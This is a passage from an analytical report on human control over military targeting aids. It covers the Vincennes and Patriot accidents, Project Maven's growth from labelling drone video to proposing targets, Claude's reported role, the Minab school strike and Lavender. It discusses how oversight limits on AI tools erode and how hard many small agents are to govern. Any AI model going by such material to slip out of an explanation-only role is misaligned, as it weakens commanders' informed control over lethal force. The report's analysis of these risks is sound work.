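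The captain was directing the gun battle and relied on an air warfare adviser sitting beside him. The large screens in front of them could not show altitude. The adviser's console could, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

Nobody has established why the coordinator reported a descent. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused range, which was falling, with altitude. A later theory is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant US Navy aircraft, so crew members who entered the old number saw data for the wrong aircraft. The recordings partly support this. One operator briefly called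 up the old number and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though it was flying at about 380. But the other aircraft was above 11,000 feet at that moment, so this reading does not explain the reported descent.

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a misleading display. An operator saw a military IFF code that Iranian F-14s had been using. He had selected the airliner while it was over Bandar Abbas, and for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept monitoring the area around the airfield as the airliner flew away. The code could therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked it to the airliner, but another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. This label made a colleague's guess look like information from the combat system, and a language model asked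 to summarise the display would have repeated it.

### Mostly true reasons for a wrong decision

The captain later recalled 16 reasons for treating the aircraft as hostile. The recordings contradict only three: the military code, the descent and an apparent turn into an attack position. Most of the others were true. The aircraft had not answered warnings, it was flying towards the ship, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. He lacked a comparable list of reasons to think it was an airliner, such as its steady climb and its civilian code.

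One of the true reasons was misleading. The captain was suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of the commercial air route. The route was 20 miles wide, so the aircraft was well inside it, but the ship's screen showed the route as a single line.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because the captain heard it only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe's argument is a good reason not to blame everything on one petty officer. But Crowe assumed that the captain would still have had all his other reasons to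 fire, and several of those had reached him through the same few people.

A second human approval did not help. The captain told the task force commander that he intended to engage an F-14, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warned it first. The commander had no usable live data link, so he relied on the captain's description of the aircraft. On USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, the captain followed the same track and judged it not to be a threat, and two of his crew thought it was an Iranian airliner, but these views never reached the captain of Vincennes. The captain of Sides had an easier decision, since the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

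Aegis had recommended nothing and its data were right, so this was not automation bias. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. That supports using software to report basic facts, since a program that copied the altitude from the track would have reported a climb. The incident also shows that an informant who cannot recommend or act can mislead a commander, especially when nobody checks the informant's account against the data.

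### Patriot and the two aircraft of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Secondary accounts date the loss of the Tornado to 22 or 23 March, depending on the time zone. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The F/A-18 was lost on 2 April.

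The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's own. The battery fired under its self-defence rules, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament. Caplin also said that the system's "wide classification criteria" contributed (The Register, *'System error' downed RAF Tornado*, 2004). The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had also failed. According to FlightGlobal (2004), investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment appeared to the crew to be working normally.

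The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The label "anti-radiation missile" was a classification rather than a recommendation, but a crew who believed it had little left to decide, because such a missile would have been heading for them.

Accounts differ on how automatic the firing was. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but links this to its communications equipment, which suggests that the unit lacked its usual contact with headquarters rather than that a computer fired by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. The Tornado inquiry says the crew had one minute to decide, which is consistent with that account.

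The F/A-18 was lost because of a false track and an ambiguous order. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the Army's later study of how its crews used the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that after the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile at the expected location and detected the F/A-18 instead.

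The standby rule was meant to stop the software from firing a missile without a person's approval. It failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the software would do next. A model confined to explanation could contribute to a similar accident if crews or other software act on its explanations in ways the reader does not expect.

| Accident | What the machine held | Time available | Where the failure began | Would barring the machine from recommending or acting have helped? |
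|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain learned of it | People's analysis of the data | No, because it had done neither |
| Tornado | "Anti-radiation missile" | About one minute | The machine's analysis | Probably not, because the crew would still have seen the classification |
| F/A-18 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Often too little to seek outside approval of a ballistic missile engagement | False radar data, followed by automatic firing | Perhaps, because a person would have had to authorise the shot |

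Even in the F/A-18 case, a person asked to authorise the shot would have been looking at what appeared to be an incoming missile.

### Whether the Patriot crews showed automation bias

Hawley is certain that crews trusted Patriot too much. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few harmless objects it could mistake for missiles. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found that the automatic mode's rules handled unusual or ambiguous tracks too poorly for that setting. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

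That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a person could not work fast enough. The Army took the results as a triumph, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the danger. Twelve years later, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

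This is convincing evidence that the Army as an organisation trusted the system too much. It is weaker evidence that the crews showed automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because their definition requires contrary evidence to be available. The Tornado's failed IFF had removed the most obvious contrary evidence, and the crew had only a minute to look for more. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley doubts that the launch crew even knew they had fired at an aircraft. He also notes that both crews acted as the Army had trained them to. A remedy aimed only at the crew's attention would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

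### Two services with similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things. Both can identify tracks automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire without further human action. But the Army and the Navy chose to use them differently.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by people |
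| Identification | Crews relied heavily on the system's classification | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement | A 1991 manual warns that IFF may malfunction and stresses the operator's responsibility |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy's towards human judgement, and that both approaches can fail. The comparison shows that a system's technical permissions don't determine how much influence it has. If two navies bought the same explanation-only model, one might treat its summaries as a prompt to check the radar and the other might treat them as the official picture.

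However, the comparison can't show which approach is safer. Patriot crews had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave less time, and there are only a handful of accidents, from different wars, to compare. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it doesn't show how that crew had trained. Under one of its rules, sailors who have little time and get no correct IFF reply are to assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that rule could make the same mistake as a badly designed program.

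Kahn and colleagues also overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the Iranian aircraft as civilian. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, and the crew had to interpret this information. The crew therefore failed to use good evidence, rather than overruling a correct answer from the system.

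### The case against the software developers

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that explanations focused on crews start too late in a system's history. He thinks the main problem is that the US military writes detailed requirements, hands them to a contractor and lets operators try the system only when it is nearly finished. By then, major changes are too expensive, so operators have to work around known faults.

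Ding's evidence on Vincennes comes partly from Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s for its developer, RCA. Jaffe had served on warships in Vietnam and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so the crew had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Government auditors later found that crews in Aegis tests could guess when and from where the simulated threats would come. Ding points out that the official report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA.

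The case is stronger for Patriot. Prewar tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. A Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that the system's IFF had performed poorly, as it had in exercises, and said it was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Ding also describes a 1991 failure that involved no misjudgement by a crew. A Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because a timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long.

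Ding's explanation fits the Tornado case better than operator bias does. The crew had not learned about a known weakness in the system, and even an experienced crew would have had little time or information to overrule the classification. Ding's explanation fits the Vincennes case less well. Other members of that crew read the correct altitude from the same kind of console, and the adviser would not have noticed a better indicator on a console he did not look at. An altitude display on the large screen might have helped, and Fogarty recommended one.

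Ding's choice of cases also limits his argument. He examines three accidents and one success, an Air Force planning tool that programmers improved with its users during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The tool schedules transport aircraft, which is very different from identifying an unknown aircraft in combat. He does not compare weapons that contractors developed in the old way with similar weapons developed alongside operators, so he cannot show how many accidents the newer method would prevent.

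The two explanations are compatible, and Hawley holds both. He blames the Army for teaching crews to trust Patriot and its purchasing system for leaving evaluation until it was too late to change the design. Poor design makes mistakes more likely, and crews who trust the system too much are less likely to catch them. Operators should therefore help test an explanation-only model while developers can still change what it shows, and someone must have the authority to delay its use if tests reveal a serious fault.

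### Training and certification

Formal qualifications did not prevent the Vincennes accident. The captain had certified all his officers for their posts, and the enlisted sailors on watch had qualified for theirs. But the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, a key post, was inexperienced and had learned on the job. Fogarty thought the information coordinator saw this officer as a weak leader and took on a leading role himself, which gave his mistaken reports more influence.

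The recordings show that while the coordinator was reporting a descent, the officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons for launching a missile, and another operator had to request control of the guidance radar more than 20 times. Firing required several human actions, but none of them required anyone to check what the aircraft was. The number of people or keystrokes involved is therefore a poor measure of human control.

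According to Hawley, Patriot units concentrated on getting crews certified, and crews earned certification by carrying out set procedures correctly. The resulting operators could run the system but, like its software, were prone to fail when a track did not fit the expected pattern.

The inquiries recommended similar changes to training. Fogarty wanted crews to practise among real or simulated airliners, and suggested missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like commercial aircraft close to simulated attackers. Hawley wants trainees to work through hard cases until they learn when to trust the system. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the Iraq shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications.

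These changes have not solved the problem. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews made the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for someone who must watch a nearly autonomous system for hours and then intervene within a minute.

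Crowe proposed a simpler precaution for Aegis ships, which was to have an officer confirm or reject any important report, such as one of descending altitude, especially if it arrives just as the captain is about to fire. The officer can check the altitude in seconds because it is on the console. This precaution would work equally well for a language model's statement about something a console can show, but an officer could not use a console to confirm a statement that an aircraft is "behaving like an attacker".

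### A more recent Aegis shootdown

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, where American ships were under attack by missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the cruiser had mistaken friendly jets for anti-ship missiles. It also found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group, and that the crew did not do enough to challenge a mistaken decision.

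The mistake resembles the loss of the Tornado, although the Navy's doctrine gives people a larger role in identifying tracks than the Army's did in 2003. It also suggests that, despite decades of experience with Aegis, a crew can still act on a wrong identification that someone could have questioned, which is the danger Crowe described.

### What accidents leave out

These accidents are too few to support a reliable error rate. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 percent. If the engagements were independent and equally likely to go wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, but Patriot did not fire in the third. Its radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery. Neither figure includes the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked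 and correctly left alone.

Accidents are also weak evidence of how much harm a habit does. If crews accepted a machine's identification without checking it on nine tracks out of ten, unchecked acceptance would turn up in most accidents even if checking would have made no difference. To learn whether checking helps, investigators would need to know how often crews checked when nothing went wrong. Laboratory experiments can supply that comparison, but they don't involve live weapons.

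Hindsight makes some evidence look clearer than it was. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18, reasoning that there had been enough information to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the board already knew the missile track was false.

Memory is unreliable too. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. It did pass through that altitude, but about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the recordings, investigators might have taken the crew's agreement as good evidence that the airliner was descending when the ship fired. Even the recordings were incomplete, because Aegis did not save what the captain and his adviser did at their consoles. An inquiry into an accident involving a language model would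 need a record of every question and answer, and of what each officer had on screen at the time.

No one has counted the accidents that automation prevented. There is no inquiry when a crew correctly ignores an airliner because of its IFF code, or when an automatic system stops a missile in time. In 1987, a year before the Vincennes accident, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, and the memory of that attack was one of the pressures on the captain of Vincennes to fire. A fair assessment of any aid, including a model that only explains, would have to count the attacks it helped crews stop and the airliners it helped them recognise, as well as the friendly aircraft they shot down while using it.

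## Language models in military commands, 2024 to 2026

Project Maven, a US military AI programme, provides the longest public record of a system's role widening over the years. In 2017 its software labelled objects in drone video. By 2026 its main product, the Maven Smart System, could propose targets, rank the forces available to strike them and pass on the order. Officers could also put questions to it through a language model.

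Maven started with a narrow role, which the people in charge widened when they saw reasons to. But nobody had limited it to explanation, so its history can't show how well such a limit would hold.

### From drone video to target options

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, explains that US drones had been recording far more video than analysts could watch. It is also the source for most of the later steps in this table.

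| Date | Step | Who authorised or announced it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven to develop software that labels objects in drone video | Robert Work |
| 2018 | Google leaves after its employees protest, and the data company Palantir soon steps in | Google, for its own withdrawal |
| 2022 | Two Pentagon bodies, the mapping agency and the AI office, divide the work | The Biden administration |
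| 2023–24 | An Army corps runs its targeting through Maven in exercises | The 18th Airborne Corps |
| By early 2024 | Image recognition helps find targets for real strikes | Not known |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's model Claude becomes available on classified networks | Palantir and Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Maven is to become a permanent programme with its own budget line | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg |
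| Later in 2026 | Software agents start to scan intelligence and offer options "within seconds" | The Pentagon's AI office, with three regional commands |

The early strikes included some on positions in the Red Sea, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The last step is Agent Network, a project the Pentagon had listed in its January 2026 AI strategy. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises that the agents will turn findings into "clearly presented options" and will not select or strike targets themselves. Even if the agents work as promised, they could narrow a full set of options to a few (level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and so make much of the choice.

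Maven went from providing information to recommending actions without using a language model. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a target that the software has detected, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares these forces by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) notes that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than all large language models.

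Senior officials knew that the role of language models was widening, approved several of the steps, and were proud of the result. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had gone "from identifying a target to now coming up with a course of action" and then to acting on it, and called this revolutionary. Palantir meant its language tools to advise from the start. In a demonstration it gave in 2023, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield and received proposed courses of action.

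A navy that wants to limit a language model to explanation can use audits and training to catch users gradually expanding its role by asking for more than they should. These measures are of little use when the leadership decides to expand the role.

### What Claude did inside Maven

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that language models let people with less training use Maven by typing questions in ordinary language. CSIS uses unpublished Palantir documents to describe three of the tools. One analyses documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets users build their own functions without writing code. The first could fit an explanation-only role. The third could be used to summarise reports or rank targets, depending on who builds the function.

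Published accounts disagree about which of these jobs Claude did.

| Source | What the language model did |
|---|---|
| Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* | Scanned and summarised documents, while Maven itself could suggest targets |
| Defense One | Coordinated other software and simplified the operator's work, without directly recommending targets |
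| A former Maven technology chief, in CSIS's account | Can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action |
| Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* | Generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets, through Maven |

These accounts may describe different tools, and the last may credit Claude with work done by Maven as a whole. None quotes an answer Claude gave an officer. Documents and demonstrations show what the software can do, but only the stored questions and answers would show whether Claude explained or recommended, and the military has not released any.

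Albergotti's account gives Claude the narrowest job, but even there Claude's output did more than inform a reader. He writes that Maven takes in material from language models alongside its other data. If a summary feeds the software that suggests targets, leaving a fact out of the summary can change the suggestion, and the officer who approves the suggestion may never see the summary.

Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude. According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a company official said their chief worry was that Anthropic had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president. The official's remark does not establish that anyone used Claude to compile a target list, or that Claude would do so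 badly. But a supplier that tests a model for summarising and can't see what users ask it cannot tell when they start using it for something untested.

### The Iran campaign and the time for each target

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

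The pace then fell. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of 342 a day overall and about 290 a day after 11 March. Other officials give 13,000 as the number of strikes, which differs from the number of targets because one target can take several strikes.

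A much higher figure, 5,000 targets a day, comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The Ukrainian site Hvylya gives the starting point as 100 targets a day, and 100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000. The figure may therefore be the product of these numbers rather than a count from an actual day. It is best read as a claim about capacity, since the Iran campaign did not come close to that rate.

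On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He added that AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems his command used.

How much time would a final decision get? Suppose *n* people each spend *h* hours a day reviewing targets, each target needs *r* reviewers, and there are *T* targets a day. Each reviewer then has

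*t* = 60*nh* ÷ (*rT*)

minutes per target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has not said how many people reviewed its targets. The table is therefore an illustration. It borrows its staffing from a comparison that CSET repeats, in which 20 people using Maven in an exercise did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The staff in the table work 12 hours a day and do nothing but review.

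| Reviewers | 342 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approving officer on duty at all hours | 4.2 minutes | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 staff, two for each target | 21 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 staff, one for each target | 42 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 2,000 staff, one for each target | 70 hours | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |

A reviewer could use 14 minutes to read a summary, open some of the reports behind it and look at a recent photograph, but an officer with 17 seconds can do little more than read the summary. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study took almost four minutes over a single claim.

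The illustration probably exaggerates the hurry on the first day. Many of the targets then were fixed sites from a list that the military had built up over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Targets that turn up during a war get no such preparation, and for those the Army's ambitions are more worrying than the Iran averages. The head of the mapping agency said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If a team of 20 divided those decisions equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

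Members of Congress heard a similar concern in September 2026. The notice for a House hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), listed the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If so, a person could approve every strike and still control very little. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none spoke for the Pentagon or Palantir. Their warning is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it at the higher rates, but it is not evidence of how long Central Command's reviewers took.

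### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll at at least 175. By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so most of what is known about its findings comes from unnamed officials.

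| Question | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Yes. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| Did Maven recommend the site? | People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that it did |
| Did staff trust Maven too much? | The same people said that some did |
| Did Claude summarise anything about the site? | Not known |
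| Did software order or launch the strike? | No account suggests this |

The outdated record is the best-established cause. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. Others later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It is unclear whether Central Command did an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy.

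In March, officials told *The New York Times* that AI was unlikely to have caused the strike on an Iranian primary school, according to Gizmodo, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Later reports gave AI a larger role. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, lists excessive reliance on AI among the investigators' findings. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

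The early and late accounts can both be right. People let the record go out of date, the software passed it on, and other people may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked it. That last mistake would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made, and it can happen even when software recommends nothing. If Maven had only displayed the record, staff who expected it to flag problems could have made the same mistake. A language model asked to summarise the file would have accurately repeated its outdated description of the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

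An explanation-only limit would therefore have offered little protection here, and a more active system might have done better. Albergotti argues that AI was unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. The military seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven now flags anomalies and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

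That is a sensible repair, and it also expands the software's role from passing on records to helping assess them. As a result, a building without a flag may look safer to strike than it did before. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. Analysts would need to know how often it misses a school as well as how often it finds one.

The Minab strike alone cannot show that AI makes such strikes more likely. Crootof (2026) discusses it alongside a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there on misidentified people, which killed ten civilians. Both happened years before Claude reached classified networks. Spreading Justice's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that Cooper told senators Minab was the one incident after more than 13,000 strikes. But he declined to estimate how many civilians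 the campaign had killed or injured, and without a proper count of mistaken strikes, nobody can calculate an error rate or compare it with earlier wars.

### Lavender and the meaning of "information"

The clearest public dispute over whether a machine's output was information or advice concerns Israel's Lavender system, which is not a language model. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war the army let them treat its output almost as an order. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army reportedly knew from checking a sample that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

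The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm an attack would be lawful.

Part of this disagreement is about labels. A database that scores people contains information, but if officers may act on a high score without looking at the reasons for it, the score works as a recommendation. The substantive dispute is over whether officers were required to examine the evidence and whether they did. The army could have had such a rule while some units ignored it. Neither account can be confirmed, because Abraham's sources were few and anonymous and the military has not opened its records to outsiders.

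If the reported error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly marked. This figure is rough because the error rate came from a sample that may not represent the list. The sources do not give the number of those people the army attacked. With that many possible errors, a score that is right nine times in ten is a poor substitute for looking at the evidence.

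To establish a language model's role, a navy has to watch what officers do between reading its output and acting on it, and measure how long they take. The supplier's description and the form of the output are not enough.

### Why Maven's role widened

Maven could already nominate targets and rank forces before the Iran campaign began, and Claude had been available on classified networks for more than a year. Wartime pressure can't explain those steps, although preparing for a fast war can. Once a conflict starts, commanders work through their prepared targets in about two weeks and demand new ones, a former senior military official told Defense One. The number of users grew most visibly during the campaign, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper.

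Staffing probably did more to change what people relied on the software for. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, a command has a strong reason to let the other 1,980 go, and then has nobody to fall back on. CSIS says that Maven speeds up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support this. The people who lose their jobs may also include those who look for mistakes. Spreading Justice reports that Central Command's office for reducing civilian deaths shrank from ten employees to one. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence while using AI more for targeting and for limiting civilian harm. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike.

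An explanation-only rule does not prevent this kind of change, because it can happen without anyone altering the model's permissions. When the second analyst leaves, the model's summary becomes the commander's only account of the evidence.

Procurement makes Maven's wider role hard to reverse. Feinberg's March memo gave Maven a permanent place in the budget, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for 2027. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A commander who wanted to go back to using it only as a display might have no other system to do the rest of the work. Access also keeps growing. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October.

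The rules on buying AI also favour speed. The January strategy requires the military to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this leaves too little time to find out where a model fails. Thirty days is also too short for the training that Wood recommends.

There is little evidence that Maven's role grew because it performed well. The growth in users shows demand for the system but doesn't measure its accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven correctly identifying about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identified fewer than 30 percent. Those figures are old, and CSIS says that the system has improved dramatically since. But Maven's role was growing while human analysts could still outperform it at the task it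 was built for, so speed seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

### Which limits have held

Pentagon policy still requires people to select targets, and no public account of the Iran campaign describes software ordering a strike. The argument that tools inevitably become agents therefore looks half right for Maven, because the software took over more of the analysis in nine years but people kept the formal authority to attack.

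The Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Air Force Times leave the decision to strike with the operator, even though they are fighting for national survival and have strong reason to want speed. One of their reasons is that automatic targeting performs poorly. An industry source said that it catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The companies may drop this limit if targeting improves, so their example is better evidence that people will restrain a system they can see failing than that they will restrain one that works.

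Suppliers have had less success in keeping models to a fixed role. When Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, the work went to Palantir. In 2026, after Anthropic tried to enforce limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, so it can now continue if one of them refuses to take part.

Agents may make any limit harder to check. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes a Pentagon intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official was not part of Agent Network, and the Pentagon tends to announce more than it has delivered. Kane and Chaudhry note that it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority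 AI projects. But a ban on recommendations that a navy can enforce on one model with one screen would be much harder to enforce on thousands of small tools, each built by a different officer for the question that officer most wanted answered.

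## What current doctrine requires of human control

Rules on human control could help keep a language model limited to explanation when its users or their leaders want it to do more. But governments wrote most of these rules for weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own, and a model that explains a track does neither. A navy therefore has to work out whether each rule covers such a model, and whether it protects anything besides the commander's right to make the final decision.

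### Control that is more than a formality

Many states and scholars argue that people must keep real and informed control over the use of force, a standard called meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in a 2013 paper on UK policy on autonomous weapons. Ministers had promised that people would always control British weapons, and Article 36 wanted them to explain what control over an individual attack would involve.

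Human control is not "meaningful" if the person's approval is a formality. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button when a computer signals, without clearly understanding the situation, is not really in control. They wanted users to have accurate information about the technology, the context and the intended result, and enough time to intervene. A model confined to explanation supplies some of that information, so it could help a commander meet the standard or merely appear to meet it.

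In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

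Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An automatic defence that reliably fired at missiles and spared airliners might track human reasons better than a tired crew. Both conditions can also fail even when a commander personally turns the firing key. On this account, confining a model to explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

### The two conditions on the warship

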